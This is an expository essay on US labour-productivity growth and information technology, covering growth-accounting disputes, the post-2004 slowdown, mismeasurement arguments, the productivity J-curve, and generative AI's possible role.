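Wholesale and retail trade are the clearest test of the dispute, because both are large, neither makes computers, and Stiroh names both among the heavy investors in IT. Labour productivity grew as follows, on the figures of Oliner and colleagues:

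| Annual growth | 1988–95 | 1995–2000 | 2000–05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale trade | 2.24 per cent | 5.41 per cent | 3.64 per cent |
| Retail trade | 2.69 per cent | 4.66 per cent | 4.00 per cent |
| Durable goods manufacturing | 3.57 per cent | 7.69 per cent | 6.04 per cent |

Durable goods, which include computers, accelerated the most of the three. But wholesale and retail trade together were almost twice as large, making up 14.4 per cent of private output in 2005 against 7.8 per cent for durable goods. At those weights, the acceleration in trade added nearly 0.4 points to growth in the late 1990s, and the acceleration in durable goods added about 0.3. Manufacturing had a somewhat larger weight in the 1990s, so the two contributions were probably about equal. Durable goods did make an outsized contribution, as Gordon argued, but he was wrong to treat the rest of the economy as showing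 no acceleration.

A study of US retailing by Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan found that most of the productivity gains came from new shops opening and old ones closing. Shops that stayed open throughout contributed very little. This is more consistent with the spread of firms that had organised themselves differently, with computers as part of the design, than with existing shops buying computers and selling more per hour. Oliner and colleagues mention Wal-Mart's supply-chain technology and Dell's practice of building computers to order as examples of what they call organisational capital.

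National accounts record the computers and software in such a system but almost none of the effort that goes into designing it, so growth accounting counts any extra gain as TFP growth rather than as a contribution from IT. People who believe that IT made the new kind of retailing possible will think this gives IT too small a share, while those who mainly credit competition and good management will think the share is about right. The productivity figures for retail and wholesale are compatible with both views.

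### Growth without an IT boom

IT investment fell sharply after 2000, when the technology boom collapsed and the economy went into recession. Productivity growth rose further, although many analysts had expected it to fall too. The first estimates put it at 3.8 per cent a year for 2000–03, which revisions later lowered to 3.4 per cent.

IT's own contribution shrank at the same time, from 1.84 points a year in 1995–2000 to 1.12 in 2000–06, according to Oliner and colleagues. It remained above its pre-1995 level, and IT still accounts for about two thirds of the step-up in growth over the whole period from 1995 to 2006. But the additional gains after 2000 came from outside IT, as the contribution of TFP growth outside the IT-producing industries rose from 0.36 points a year in the late 1990s to 1.17 in 2000–06.

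One possible explanation is that IT raised productivity after a delay. Firms had bought the equipment in the 1990s and may have needed several years to learn how to use it well. If so, the industries that invested most heavily in IT in the 1990s should have made the largest productivity gains after 2000. Oliner and colleagues looked for this pattern and did not find it. They concede that the test would not work if every industry had come to depend on IT, since there would be no low-IT industries for comparison. They also regard that version of the theory as untestable.

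Oliner and colleagues found better evidence for cost-cutting. Gordon had suggested in 2003 that "savage cost cutting and layoffs" followed the profit boom of the late 1990s. To test this, they ranked their sixty industries by the change in each one's profit share between 1997 and 2001. From 2001 to 2004, hours worked in the half where profit shares had done worst grew 2 percentage points a year more slowly than in the other half, and labour productivity grew about 3 points faster. Output growth did not differ reliably between the halves, which suggests that firms under pressure were producing about as much with fewer hours, not just responding to different demand. IT intensity made no clear difference to productivity growth in these years.

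The pattern was new, since they found little evidence of it when they ran a similar test on the recession of the early 1990s. They also regard such gains as one-time events, because a firm cannot cut the same spare staff twice.

Another part of the growth came from shifts between industries. In the 1990s, hours worked tended to grow faster in industries with low output per hour, which reduced overall productivity growth by 0.21 percentage points a year in 1995–2000. After 2000, shifts in hours between industries added 0.10 points a year. Changes in the use of materials and purchased services, possibly including outsourcing, also went from reducing productivity growth to raising it. Without these effects, productivity growth in the industry figures did not accelerate after 2000.

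Both explanations would lose some importance if the official figures had the timing wrong. Oliner and colleagues added estimates of unrecorded investment in training, organisation and similar assets to output. On this measure, labour productivity grew by 2.95 per cent a year in 1995–2000 and 2.43 per cent in 2000–06, which moves the peak back to the years of the IT boom. But they had no direct measure of this investment for the whole period and inferred it mainly from IT spending, so the two rise and fall together largely by assumption. Martin Baily, who discussed the paper, was not persuaded that this could replace direct observation, and thought the paper relied too heavily on IT and gave too little attention to restructuring. A separate series based more on direct evidence also slows after 2000, though less sharply, which gives the adjustment some support.

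### Forecasts made from the boom

By 2001 economists disagreed about what the revival meant for the future. As Jorgenson described the debate, one side saw the 1990s as the 1970s in reverse. Oil shocks and other bad luck had brought slow growth and high inflation in the 1970s, and good luck, including cheap IT, was temporarily bringing the opposite, so this side expected a level effect. The other side expected a growth effect because they thought IT had permanently improved the growth prospects of the United States.

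Jorgenson expected IT prices to keep falling, but he warned against projecting the recent acceleration in the IT-producing industries indefinitely, because it depended on chip makers keeping to a two-year cycle. Oliner and Sichel were also cautious, though they suspected a sizeable part of the boost would last for several years.

Between 1997 and 2001, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic projections for the US Congress, more than doubled its ten-year projection of productivity growth. The revision at first seemed justified, because growth remained high for several years even without an IT boom.

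By early 2007 growth had already weakened, but most forecasters expected only a modest decline from the pace of the previous decade. The forecasts that Oliner and colleagues surveyed, most of them looking ten years ahead, put annual labour productivity growth between 2.0 and 2.6 per cent. The lowest was Gordon's and the highest came from the White House's Council of Economic Advisers. The CBO expected 2.3 per cent. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh projected about 2.4 per cent, down from their October 2006 projection of 2.5 per cent.

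All of these forecasts were too optimistic. From the end of 2007 to the end of 2019, labour productivity in the non-farm business sector grew by about 1.5 per cent a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, almost exactly the rate of 1973–95. After ten years at 1.5 per cent, output per hour is about 7.5 per cent lower than it would have been at the CBO's rate, and about 8.5 per cent lower than at 2.4 per cent. Jorgenson and his co-authors forecast productivity for a somewhat broader part of the economy, but that difference is unlikely to explain a miss of this size.

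Oliner and colleagues did better by giving a range. They calculated the long-run growth their model would produce under different assumptions, and got 1.5 to 3.1 per cent a year, with a midpoint of 2¼ per cent. The result depended heavily on TFP growth outside the IT-producing industries. For the top of the range, they assumed this would continue at 0.98 per cent a year, a little below its pace since 2000. For the bottom, they assumed it would return to 0.19 per cent, its average for 1973–2000, and this pessimistic case came closest to what happened.

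## Why the boost faded after 2004

Labour productivity in US private business outside farming grew by about 3 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004, and by about half that rate over the next eight years. Computers kept improving rapidly throughout both periods. Anyone who expects better computing to keep raising the growth rate has to explain this slowdown.

### How the contribution can shrink while computers improve

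At a hypothetical wholesaler, staff collect goods from the shelves using paper lists. Over ten years the firm buys scanners, links its stock records to its suppliers' and rearranges the warehouse around the new system. By the end, an hour of work moves 10 per cent more goods than it would have under the old system. If every firm in the economy gained as much, output per hour would grow about 1 percentage point a year faster than usual for ten years. The extra growth would then stop, because the reorganisation would be complete. The table assumes underlying growth of 1.5 per cent a year and starts output per hour at 100.

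| | Growth in years 1–10 | Growth in years 11–20 | Output per hour after 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reorganisation | 1.5 per cent | 1.5 per cent | 116 | 135 |
| Reorganisation | 2.5 per cent | 1.5 per cent | 128 | 149 |

This is a level effect. In year 11 the wholesaler can buy scanners that work twice as fast, but they save little because its staff no longer spend much time waiting for scanners. Keeping growth at 2.5 per cent would take a second reorganisation worth another 10 per cent. For growth to keep accelerating, each reorganisation would have to be larger or quicker than the one before.

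The contributions that growth accounting assigns directly to IT can also shrink. The gain from using IT depends on how fast the stock of IT capital grows, so computers that improve at a steady pace add at best a steady amount to growth. Part of the boost in the late 1990s came from an unusually fast fall in chip prices. When that fall slowed, the contribution dropped, even though computers were still getting cheaper.

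The productivity gain from producing IT depends on the size of the domestic industry. If three quarters of a country's computer production moves abroad, its computer makers add only a quarter as much to national TFP growth, even if their technology improves as fast as before.

### IT's contribution before, during and after the boom

Oliner and Sichel later worked with David Byrne of the Federal Reserve to extend the growth accounts to 2012 in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (2013). All figures in the table are percentage points of annual labour productivity growth.

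| Source of growth | 1974–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using IT | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Making IT and chips | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| All IT | 0.77 | 1.50 | 0.64 |
| TFP outside IT production | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Everything else | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Labour productivity growth | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |

After 2004, IT contributed slightly less to labour productivity growth than it had before the boom, though it still accounted for about two fifths of that growth. Part of the decline came from offshoring, which was largely why makers of computers, communications equipment and chips lost more than 70 per cent of their share of US business output between 2000 and 2012.

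TFP growth in the rest of the economy fell by 0.84 points, almost as much as the contribution of IT, which fell by 0.86. IT may also have caused some of the decline in TFP growth, but growth accounting cannot show how much.

### Whether chips stopped improving

The official price index for microprocessors, adjusted for quality, fell by about 50 per cent a year from the late 1990s to 2007, but hardly at all in 2012. This suggested that progress in chips had stalled, which would easily explain why the boost ended.

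Byrne and colleagues thought the index understated the fall in chip prices. Intel had once cut the list prices of its older chips when better ones came out, but by the mid-2000s it often left them unchanged. If customers were getting growing discounts on the older chips, an index based on list prices would miss much of the decline. Byrne and colleagues therefore built a hedonic index that used only each chip's launch price. It fell by 36 per cent a year from 2006 to 2011, which is slower than in the late 1990s but still very fast. On standard tests, the performance of Intel's chips improved by roughly 30 per cent a year from 2001 to 2012, also below the pace of the 1990s.

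They also measured how long the industry took to bring out a new generation of chips, with features 30 per cent narrower than the last. The average was 3 years before 1993, 1.9 years from 1993 to 2003 and 2.3 years from 2003 to 2012. This evidence looks weaker now than it did in 2013, because *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) reports that features shrank far more slowly after 2003. Manufacturers kept announcing new generations on the grounds that performance was still improving at the old rate.

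The evidence on prices and performance doesn't depend on how manufacturers count generations, and later data support it. In 2007 a $349 graphics processor could do 0.3 trillion calculations a second, and in 2024 a $299 one could do 15.1 trillion. The price of a given amount of computing on these chips fell by about 24 per cent a year over those 17 years. Progress in chips slowed from its peak but never came close to stopping.

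### The 2013 scenarios

Because chips were still improving, Byrne and colleagues concluded that the IT revolution was not over. Using a growth model, they estimated that labour productivity would grow by 0.88 to 2.82 per cent a year in the long run, depending on the assumptions. Their baseline was 1.80 per cent, and a more optimistic scenario gave 2.47 per cent.

For their optimistic scenario, Byrne and colleagues assumed that chip prices would fall 6 percentage points a year faster than in the baseline, with smaller changes for computers, software and communications equipment. Faster progress in making IT adds only 0.08 points to growth directly. Another 0.27 points come from faster TFP growth in all other industries, and about 0.31 from the extra investment that results. But the TFP gains in other industries are not derived from cheaper chips in the model. They rest on an assumption that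 cheaper IT would lead other firms to innovate more. The scenario therefore shows how much such a response would add to growth, but gives no reason to expect it.

Productivity grew about 1.5 per cent a year from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019, less than in either scenario, and growth was especially weak in the first half of the 2010s. *Reassessing Longer-Run U.S. Growth* (Fernald 2016) puts growth in GDP per hour at only 0.47 per cent a year from 2010 to 2015, though this figure covers the whole economy, including government. Gordon's 1.55 per cent, the lowest of the forecasts that Byrne and colleagues collected for comparison, was the closest. However, Byrne and colleagues had in mind a period five to ten years ahead, or roughly 2018 to 2023, and the pandemic makes the second half of that period hard to interpret.

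### A slowdown that began before the recession

Productivity growth slowed before the financial crisis and the deep recession that began at the end of 2007, according to John Fernald, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. In *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession* (2014), he used a statistical test to find when average productivity growth changed. He dated the slowdown to the end of 2003 when he measured output by spending, and to the start of 2006 when he measured it by income. Using a different method, James Kahn and Robert Rich found that by early 2005 the economy was almost certainly in a period of slow growth.

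The slowdown was harder for forecasters to see at the time. Almost every annual revision of the official figures after 2005 lowered the estimated path of productivity, which helps explain why so many people in early 2007 still expected rapid productivity growth to continue.

Fernald then looked at which industries had slowed. He set aside IT producers, along with natural resources, construction, property and finance, where the housing and commodity booms might have distorted the figures. He ranked the remaining industries by the share of their income that went to IT capital, and classed the top half, measured by value added, as intensive IT users. TFP grew as follows:

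| Annual TFP growth, per cent | 1987–95 | 1995–2000 | 2000–04 | 2004–07 | Share of private business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT producers | 10.5 | 16.5 | 11.8 | 9.0 | 5 per cent |
| Intensive IT users | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.4 | 34 per cent |
| Other industries | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 35 per cent |
| Natural resources, construction, property and finance | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −1.4 | 26 per cent |
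| All private business | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 100 per cent |

Growth in industries that used IT intensively slowed by 3.5 percentage points after 2004. Given these industries' share of the economy, that accounts for about 1.2 points of the 1.55-point slowdown in private business. IT producers account for less than 0.2 points because they are a small part of the economy. Growth in industries that used little IT did not slow before the recession.

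In wholesale trade, for example, TFP grew by 5.1 per cent a year in 2000–04 but by only 0.4 per cent a year in 2004–07. Growth in output per worker in IT-intensive industries slowed in every state but not in Washington, D.C., while in wholesale trade it slowed in every state and in D.C.

Fernald describes the whole episode as a "drawn-out level effect". In his account, firms that bought computers in the 1990s also spent heavily on redesigning their work. Most of that effort went unrecorded, so productivity looked worse than it was at first, and better than it was later. By the mid-2000s, firms had made the easy gains. A retail chain, for example, can reorganise its supply system around computers once, and its later improvements are smaller.

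This is hard to reconcile with the findings of Oliner and colleagues, who looked for a delayed payoff from 1990s IT investment and did not find one. Fernald had several more years of data, measured TFP, and ranked industries by IT's share of all income rather than of capital income. Those differences may explain the conflict, but four years is a short period for identifying a surge. Some of the 2000–04 gains may also have come from cost-cutting after profits fell, and that part would have been temporary anyway.

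### The crisis, weak investment and fewer new firms

The slowdown began before the financial crisis, so the crisis did not cause it, but it could have prolonged it. Fernald compared the recession with the nine before it and found that TFP fell by about 5 per cent relative to its trend and then recovered quickly, much as it had after other deep recessions. He also cites Nicholas Oulton and María Sebastiá-Barriel, who found that financial crises in developed countries did not significantly change the long-run level of TFP.

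The collapse in house prices might also have hurt productivity by making it harder to start a business, since many people borrow against their homes to do so. Fernald tested this by comparing states. Labour productivity did worse where house prices fell more between 2006 and 2009, but mainly in construction, property and finance. He found almost no connection in the IT-intensive industries.

Weak investment explains the years after 2010 better than it explains the start of the slowdown. Business investment grew by 5 to 6 per cent a year both from 1995 to 2004 and from 2004 to 2007, but after the recession the capital stock grew more slowly than at any time since the Second World War. Firms had laid off so many people that they had equipment to spare, and as they hired again, capital per hour worked fell. This is why labour productivity grew so slowly after 2010, when TFP growth was only a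 little below its average for 1973–95. Low investment may also be partly a result of slow TFP growth, because firms buy less equipment when they see fewer profitable ways to use it.

Other economists point to declining business dynamism, meaning that fewer new firms start up and fewer jobs move from failing firms to growing ones. Lindsey (2015), in *Understanding the Growth Slowdown*, a collection from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, summarises the evidence from John Haltiwanger and his co-authors. The decline may have been harmless for a long time, because much of it came from big retail chains replacing small shops, but since 2000 it has also affected technology companies and publicly listed firms. New shops produced most of retailing's productivity gains in the 1990s, so a shortage of new firms could plausibly slow the spread of better methods.

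Fernald objects that such a gradual trend is unlikely to have caused an abrupt slowdown. In 2016 he added that cause and effect may run the other way, with fewer people starting firms because there are fewer opportunities to exploit. Neither point rules the explanation out. The decline among technology firms began at about the right time, and a less dynamic economy may have made the slowdown deeper or longer. But it does not explain why the slowdown was so much worse in industries that relied on IT. (Measurement error is a further possibility, although Fernald found a slowdown both in industries where statisticians can measure output well and in those where they cannot.)

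### Light bulbs, dynamos and microscopes

Some inventions may raise growth for much longer than others. Baily and colleagues distinguish three kinds, each named after an example.

The light bulb made work safer and easier to see. Productivity grew faster while factories and offices were installing it, and once they all had it, the extra growth ended. (They admit that this simplifies the history, since demand for lighting also led to the building of central power stations.)

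The dynamo, which turns mechanical power into electricity, is their example of a general-purpose technology. Early factories drove their machines with belts from a central steam engine. Replacing the belts with wires and electric motors saved energy, a gain of the light-bulb kind. It also produced further gains by letting firms rearrange the whole factory, since machines no longer had to stand where the belts could reach them. Each of these gains eventually fades, so growth stays high only if new ones keep arriving, which is more likely when the core technology keeps improving.

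The microscope made research more productive. Inventions like this make discoveries easier, so they can produce a lasting rise in the growth rate, called a growth effect.

Baily and his co-authors classify both the computer and the internet as general-purpose technologies. Among the inventions that followed the computer, they mention office software, cash machines and internet routing equipment. This puts computers in the same class as the dynamo, but their boost to growth lasted only about a decade. Smartphones, cloud computing and machine learning all spread after 2004 without bringing it back. A technology can therefore meet every test for a general-purpose technology and still add little to growth for long periods.

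A technology can raise productivity growth more than once. The economist Chad Syverson has pointed out that electricity, after a long delay, raised US productivity growth for about a decade, and that growth then slowed before picking up again. The slowdown after 2004 is good evidence that one wave of gains from IT ended, but it does not rule out another. Fernald named a second burst of IT-led growth as a risk to his low forecast. But electricity is a single precedent, and a second wave as large as the first would only return labour productivity growth to about 3 per cent a year.

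Baily and colleagues think that generative AI, which produces material such as text, code and images, resembles both the dynamo and the microscope. Their spring 2026 article, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, updates their evidence. Adoption is already wide, though estimates vary greatly. A representative Census Bureau survey found that 17 per cent of US firms used some form of AI in March 2026, while a McKinsey survey of mostly big companies found 88 per cent in November 2025. Half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13 per cent did so daily.

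Inventions that build on generative AI include agents that edit and test code on their own and software that helps robots navigate. The technology itself is also improving fast. Up to 2024, the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months. On these criteria, the case for calling generative AI a general-purpose technology is strong.

The evidence that AI resembles the microscope is less direct. Scientists use the chatbot Claude far more than their share of employment would suggest. Since 2023, about 60 listed companies a quarter have mentioned AI in connection with research when presenting results to investors. AI-related patents have run about 50 per cent above their earlier level since 2019, but that rise began several years before ChatGPT came out. These figures all measure activity. They don't show whether AI has made research more productive, meaning that the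 same budget now yields more discoveries.

Even if generative AI belongs in both groups, the gains may take a long time to arrive. Engineers had worked out the basic design of the electronic computer by the end of the 1940s, but the productivity surge came some fifty years later. In *Generative AI* (June 2026), Baily, Byrne and colleagues expect a lasting rise in productivity but describe the time frame as "lengthy". They also warned in the spring article that the gains from machine learning and other earlier kinds of IT may be fading. If so, generative AI will have to replace those gains just to keep productivity growing at its recent rate.

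## Whether the gains were unmeasured or only delayed

Some economists and technologists dispute that IT stopped adding much to growth after 2004. They say either that the gains continued but GDP leaves them out, or that the gains are still to come. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee argue both. In Lindsey's summary of their case, much of the benefit of computing comes from free services that GDP doesn't count, and the slowdown is a "lull" before another big wave.

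### Free services and consumer surplus

Suppose a driver would pay up to $60 a year for a phone app that gives directions. If the app costs $20, GDP includes that $20, and the driver gets $40 of value above the price, which economists call consumer surplus. If the app is free, the surplus is the full $60, and the app adds nothing to household spending in GDP. GDP may even fall, because the driver stops buying road maps.

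Many free services earn money from advertising. The national accounts treat advertising as a cost to the firms that buy it, not as something households consume, and they have long treated broadcast television the same way. In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) discuss an alternative in which households receive these services in exchange for watching advertisements. This treatment raises the level of US GDP by about 0.5 per cent but hardly affects growth, because advertising is a small and fairly stable share of the economy.

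GDP has never included consumer surplus, and older products such as refrigerators and antibiotics provided a lot of it. The slowdown is therefore an illusion only if unrecorded benefits grew much faster after 2004 than before.

Free services have no price, so economists often estimate their value from the time people spend on them. Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow introduced this approach for the internet in 2006. Brynjolfsson and Joo Hee Oh later used it to estimate that the surplus from free digital services grew by an average of $25.2 billion a year from 2002 to 2011. Adding this to business output would raise productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. Byrne and colleagues object to adding it because people produce these benefits with their own leisure time, much as they do when they play football with their children.

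Kurzweil uses a cruder version to explain why his growth forecast failed. He values time on social media at the minimum wage, in a passage from his 2024 book that the Foundation for American Innovation quotes. American adults who used social media spent an average of 35 minutes a day on Facebook in 2020, or about 213 hours a year. At $7.25 an hour, that time is worth about $1,540 each, or $287 billion in total. His estimate for all social media is more than $1 trillion, compared with $36.1 billion of advertising revenue.

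This method overstates the benefit, because someone who gives up an hour of television for an hour of Facebook gains only the difference in value between the two. Even the full $1 trillion was only about 5 per cent of US GDP in 2020. If all of it had appeared since 2004, it would have added about 0.3 points a year to growth, or roughly a fifth of the slowdown.

Kurzweil also points out that MIT paid $3.1 million for a computer in 1963, while a smartphone hundreds of thousands of times as powerful adds only a few hundred dollars to GDP. The Foundation for American Innovation explains this more simply, arguing that each improvement in computing is worth less to the buyer than the one before.

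### Whether the missing output is large enough to notice

Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, calculated that US GDP in 2015 would have been about $2.7 trillion, or 15 per cent, higher if labour productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 pace. For mismeasurement to explain the whole slowdown, the average American would need to have received $8,400 of benefits in 2015 that did not exist in 2004 and that GDP did not record.

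Most of the new services require internet access, so Syverson collected estimates of its consumer surplus and updated them to 2015:

| Basis of the estimate | Consumer surplus in 2015 | Share of the missing $2.7 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Households switching from dial-up to broadband | $17–26 billion | At most 1 per cent |
| Demand for internet service at different prices | $96 billion | 4 per cent |
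| Households' broadband purchases | Up to $132 billion | 5 per cent |
| Time spent online (Goolsbee and Klenow's method) | $842 billion | 31 per cent |

The largest estimate relies on the generous assumptions that nearly 11 hours of everyone's day are leisure and that each hour is worth the average after-tax wage of $21.90.

The industries that make digital products, even defined broadly to include film and broadcasting, made up only 7.7 per cent of GDP in 2004. Syverson calculated that if they had produced all the output missing in the slowdown, their output per worker would have risen by 363 per cent in 11 years. In durable goods manufacturing, the fastest-growing major sector of the 1995–2004 boom, output per worker rose by 83 per cent.

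National income provides another check. A firm that gives its product away still pays its workers, so their wages count as income even though nobody spends money on the product. Total income did exceed total spending after 2004, by an average of 0.4 per cent of GDP. But the gap opened in 1998, when productivity was growing fast, and after 2004 the share of income going to profits rose while the share going to wages fell.

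The slowdown was also international. Labour productivity growth fell in 29 of the 30 rich countries Syverson examined, from an average of 2.58 per cent a year in 1995–2004 to 1.38 per cent in 2005–14. Spain was the exception. The size of the fall was unrelated to the share of households with broadband or the share of IT industries in the economy. Syverson's slides *The Productivity J-Curve* (2022), which use later data, show slowdowns in 27 of 32 countries. Tyler Cowen found the international evidence persuasive and concluded, in a column excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Productivity slowdown or measurement problem?* (2016), that an undervalued technology sector does not explain much of the slowdown.

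The international comparison is weaker evidence about free services than about IT production. People in countries that make no software can still use Google, so a country's IT output is a poor guide to its unrecorded benefits. The broadband figures are more relevant, but they cover only 25 countries and date from 2007, before most people had smartphones. For free services, the best evidence is the small size of the estimated surplus.

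### Errors in the prices of computers

If official price indexes miss improvements in quality, they understate how much IT the economy produces. Byrne and colleagues compared the official indexes with ones from outside research. There was little direct research on software prices, so they made a rough adjustment for software.

| Annual price change, per cent | 1995–2004, official | 1995–2004, corrected | 2004–14, official | 2004–14, corrected |
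|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and related equipment | −19.3 | −27.3 | −6.6 | −18.6 |
| Communications equipment | −5.4 | −11.2 | −2.7 | −10.3 |
| Software | −1.1 | −2.5 | 0.1 | −0.8 |

Some of the official figures are implausible. From 2010 the price index for personal computers moved almost exactly in line with their average selling price, which would mean that the computers had not improved at all in five years. The official prices of imported computers also fell 14 percentage points a year more slowly than those of American ones, yet imports' share of the market rose from 50 to 90 per cent. Buyers are unlikely to have switched to imports if their prices had risen so much relative to those of American computers.

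The error in computer prices grew after 2004, from 8 to 12 points a year, but it affected GDP less. When a firm imports a computer, correcting for quality raises investment and imports by the same amount, so GDP stays the same. Only errors in the prices of American-made equipment change GDP, and US production of computers and communications equipment shrank from 2.9 per cent of business output in the late 1990s to 0.5 per cent in 2014.

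Byrne and colleagues then corrected for all these errors and added business spending on things like training, design and reorganisation. Their corrections raise labour productivity growth from 3.26 to 3.75 per cent a year in 1995–2004 and from 1.44 to 1.62 per cent in 2004–14, so the slowdown grows from about 1.8 to 2.1 percentage points. Faster internet connections and the wider choice of goods online add about 0.08 points a year after 2004, compared with 0.03 points before.

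Correcting investment prices can even lower estimated TFP growth, because investment adds to the capital stock. Suppose investment is 20 per cent of output, capital earns 35 per cent of income, and statisticians understate investment growth by 5 percentage points every year. They then understate output growth by 1 point (20 per cent of 5). Eventually they understate growth of the capital stock by 5 points too, and so understate capital's contribution to output growth by 1.75 points (35 per cent of 5). True TFP growth is then 0.75 points lower than the official figure.

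Serious errors were also common before 2004. Video recorders and mobile phones entered the US consumer price index about ten years after they went on sale, when their prices had fallen by about 80 per cent. In the 1990s an official commission led by the economist Michael Boskin estimated that missed quality improvements in new goods were worth at least 0.5 per cent a year.

The Harvard economist Martin Feldstein still thought the official figures were badly misleading. He argued in *The U.S. Underestimates Growth*, a 2015 Wall Street Journal article, that they miss much of the value of new and better products. His complaint covers the whole economy, including medicine, so evidence about computers and websites cannot settle it. One of his main points is that statisticians often judge an improvement in quality by what it adds to the cost of production, so an improvement that costs the manufacturer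 nothing may not be counted.

Byrne and colleagues concede part of this. They say their confidence in the IT price indexes has fallen markedly, even after their own corrections, because 68 per cent of IT investment is now in software and specialised equipment, where prices are hardest to measure. For example, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from roughly $1 million in 2008 to $1,000 in 2015, but official prices for most kinds of specialised electronic equipment have risen since the late 1990s. In the collection that Lindsey edited, Amar Bhidé goes further than Feldstein and considers productivity figures basically useless.

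Feldstein is probably right that true growth is higher than the official rate. But to explain the slowdown, the error would have to have grown by about 1.5 percentage points a year after 2004, and the errors economists have estimated did not grow nearly that much.

Even if he were right about the slowdown too, it would not help anyone forecasting a growth explosion, because the usual threshold of 30 per cent a year refers to GDP. Someone who attributes weak growth since 2004 to unrecorded benefits needs to explain why future benefits will be recorded. One possible reason, which the Foundation for American Innovation mentions, is that firms learn to charge each customer close to the most that customer would pay. If future benefits also went unrecorded, they would raise neither GDP nor the tax revenue that some technologists expect to pay off the national debt. People might still be much better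 off, but forecasting that requires a separate measure of welfare, chosen in advance.

### The productivity J-curve

Syverson, whose work did much to weaken the case for unmeasured gains, also helped develop the main theory of delayed gains. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) gives a general model of the pattern Fernald described for the 1990s, in which unrecorded spending on reorganisation makes measured productivity too low at first and too high later.

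Suppose a firm's only recorded input is labour, and its staff work 100 hours a year and normally produce 100 units of goods. In year 1 they spend 10 of those hours redesigning the work around new software. In year 2 they spend all 100 hours on production, and the new design yields 12 extra units before it becomes obsolete.

| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours spent making goods | 100 | 90 | 100 |
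| Hours spent on the redesign | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Recorded output | 100 | 90 | 112 |
| Unrecorded investment | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Measured TFP | 100 | 90 | 112 |
| True TFP | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In year 1 the firm's true output is 100 units, but 10 of them are an unrecorded investment in the redesign. In year 2 the 12 extra units return the 10 invested plus 20 per cent, so they are income from capital and not a gain in TFP. Measured TFP falls by 10 per cent and then rises by 24 per cent, while true TFP stays the same. If the redesign had yielded 20 extra units, the 8 beyond the normal return would be a real gain, and true TFP would rise to 107 while measured TFP rose to 120.

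The same reasoning applies to a whole economy. Let h be unrecorded investment as a share of true output, which is recorded output plus unrecorded investment.

1. True output growth equals (1 − h) times the growth of recorded output, plus h times the growth of unrecorded investment.
2. Firms already pay the wages of everyone involved, so the extra output adds to the income of capital. Labour's share of income becomes (1 − h) times its recorded share, and capital's share becomes (1 − h) times its recorded share plus h.
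3. Assume that unrecorded capital grows at the same rate as recorded capital. Subtracting the contributions of labour and capital from true output growth then gives:

> True TFP growth = (1 − h) × measured TFP growth + h × (growth of unrecorded investment − growth of capital)

Suppose h is 5 per cent, capital grows by 4 per cent a year and measured TFP grows by 1 per cent. If unrecorded investment is growing by 20 per cent a year, true TFP growth is 1.75 per cent. If unrecorded investment has stopped growing, it is only 0.75 per cent. Unrecorded investment that is large but steady barely distorts measured TFP growth, so the theory depends on booms in that investment.

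### Estimates from the stock market

Nobody records this investment, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from share prices. If a firm with an extra dollar of software is worth three dollars more to investors, the other two dollars may reflect the training and reorganisation that went with the software. Counting the unrecorded investment that accompanied computer hardware and software, they estimate that US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figure.

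That gap is in the level of TFP and could have built up over decades, so it does not show that growth held up after 2004. *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, for software, annual TFP growth was understated by at most 0.7 percentage points after 2006. That is less than half of the 1.55-point fall in TFP growth that Fernald found after 2004.

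Bounfour and colleagues applied the method to listed firms in five countries from 2006 to 2020 and found a larger effect in the United States. Official figures understated US TFP growth by up to 1.4 percentage points a year because of software, and by 1.6 points in 2019 when research and organisational spending were included. The effect was much smaller in France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, where productivity growth also slowed, so a boom in unrecorded investment cannot be the general explanation for the slowdown.

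The US estimates depend on investors valuing firms correctly. If share prices were too high, or reflected monopoly profits, the method would count the excess as unrecorded investment. Bounfour and colleagues also had no software figures for individual firms, so they estimated them mostly from industry averages. Some of their results for other countries implied negative unrecorded investment. They replaced these with the average for all five countries, but report that assuming zero instead leads to the same conclusions.

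Evidence from spending is mixed. In *Unveiling the J-curve*, Bijnens, Konings and Putseys used records of transactions between Belgian businesses to measure firms' spending on software, training, design and organisation, and found a J-curve within firms. But when Byrne and colleagues added spending on training, organisation and similar assets to the accounts for the whole US economy, the slowdown in TFP growth narrowed by only about 0.1 points. Spending data probably miss some of the effort, such as managers' time, while share prices also reflect many other things. The J-curve is therefore a plausible explanation for part of the US slowdown, but its size is very uncertain.

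### Putting a date on the payoff

Unlike unrecorded benefits to consumers, delayed gains eventually raise measured GDP growth, so they can support a forecast. Bounfour and colleagues think the payoff may have begun, citing US labour productivity growth of 2.1 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent in the previous business cycle. Brynjolfsson reads the figures for 2025 in a similar way. But in Bounfour and colleagues' own estimates, the United States had not reached the payoff phase by 2020, when their data end, because firms kept adding new unrecorded investment faster than the old investment paid off.

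The possible boost to measured growth is also limited. If measured growth came to exceed true growth by as much as Bounfour and colleagues think it once fell short, that would add 1.6 percentage points a year, and only for a time. Projecting that inflated rate forward would repeat the mistake forecasters made in 2001. Anything close to an explosion would have to come from the technology itself.

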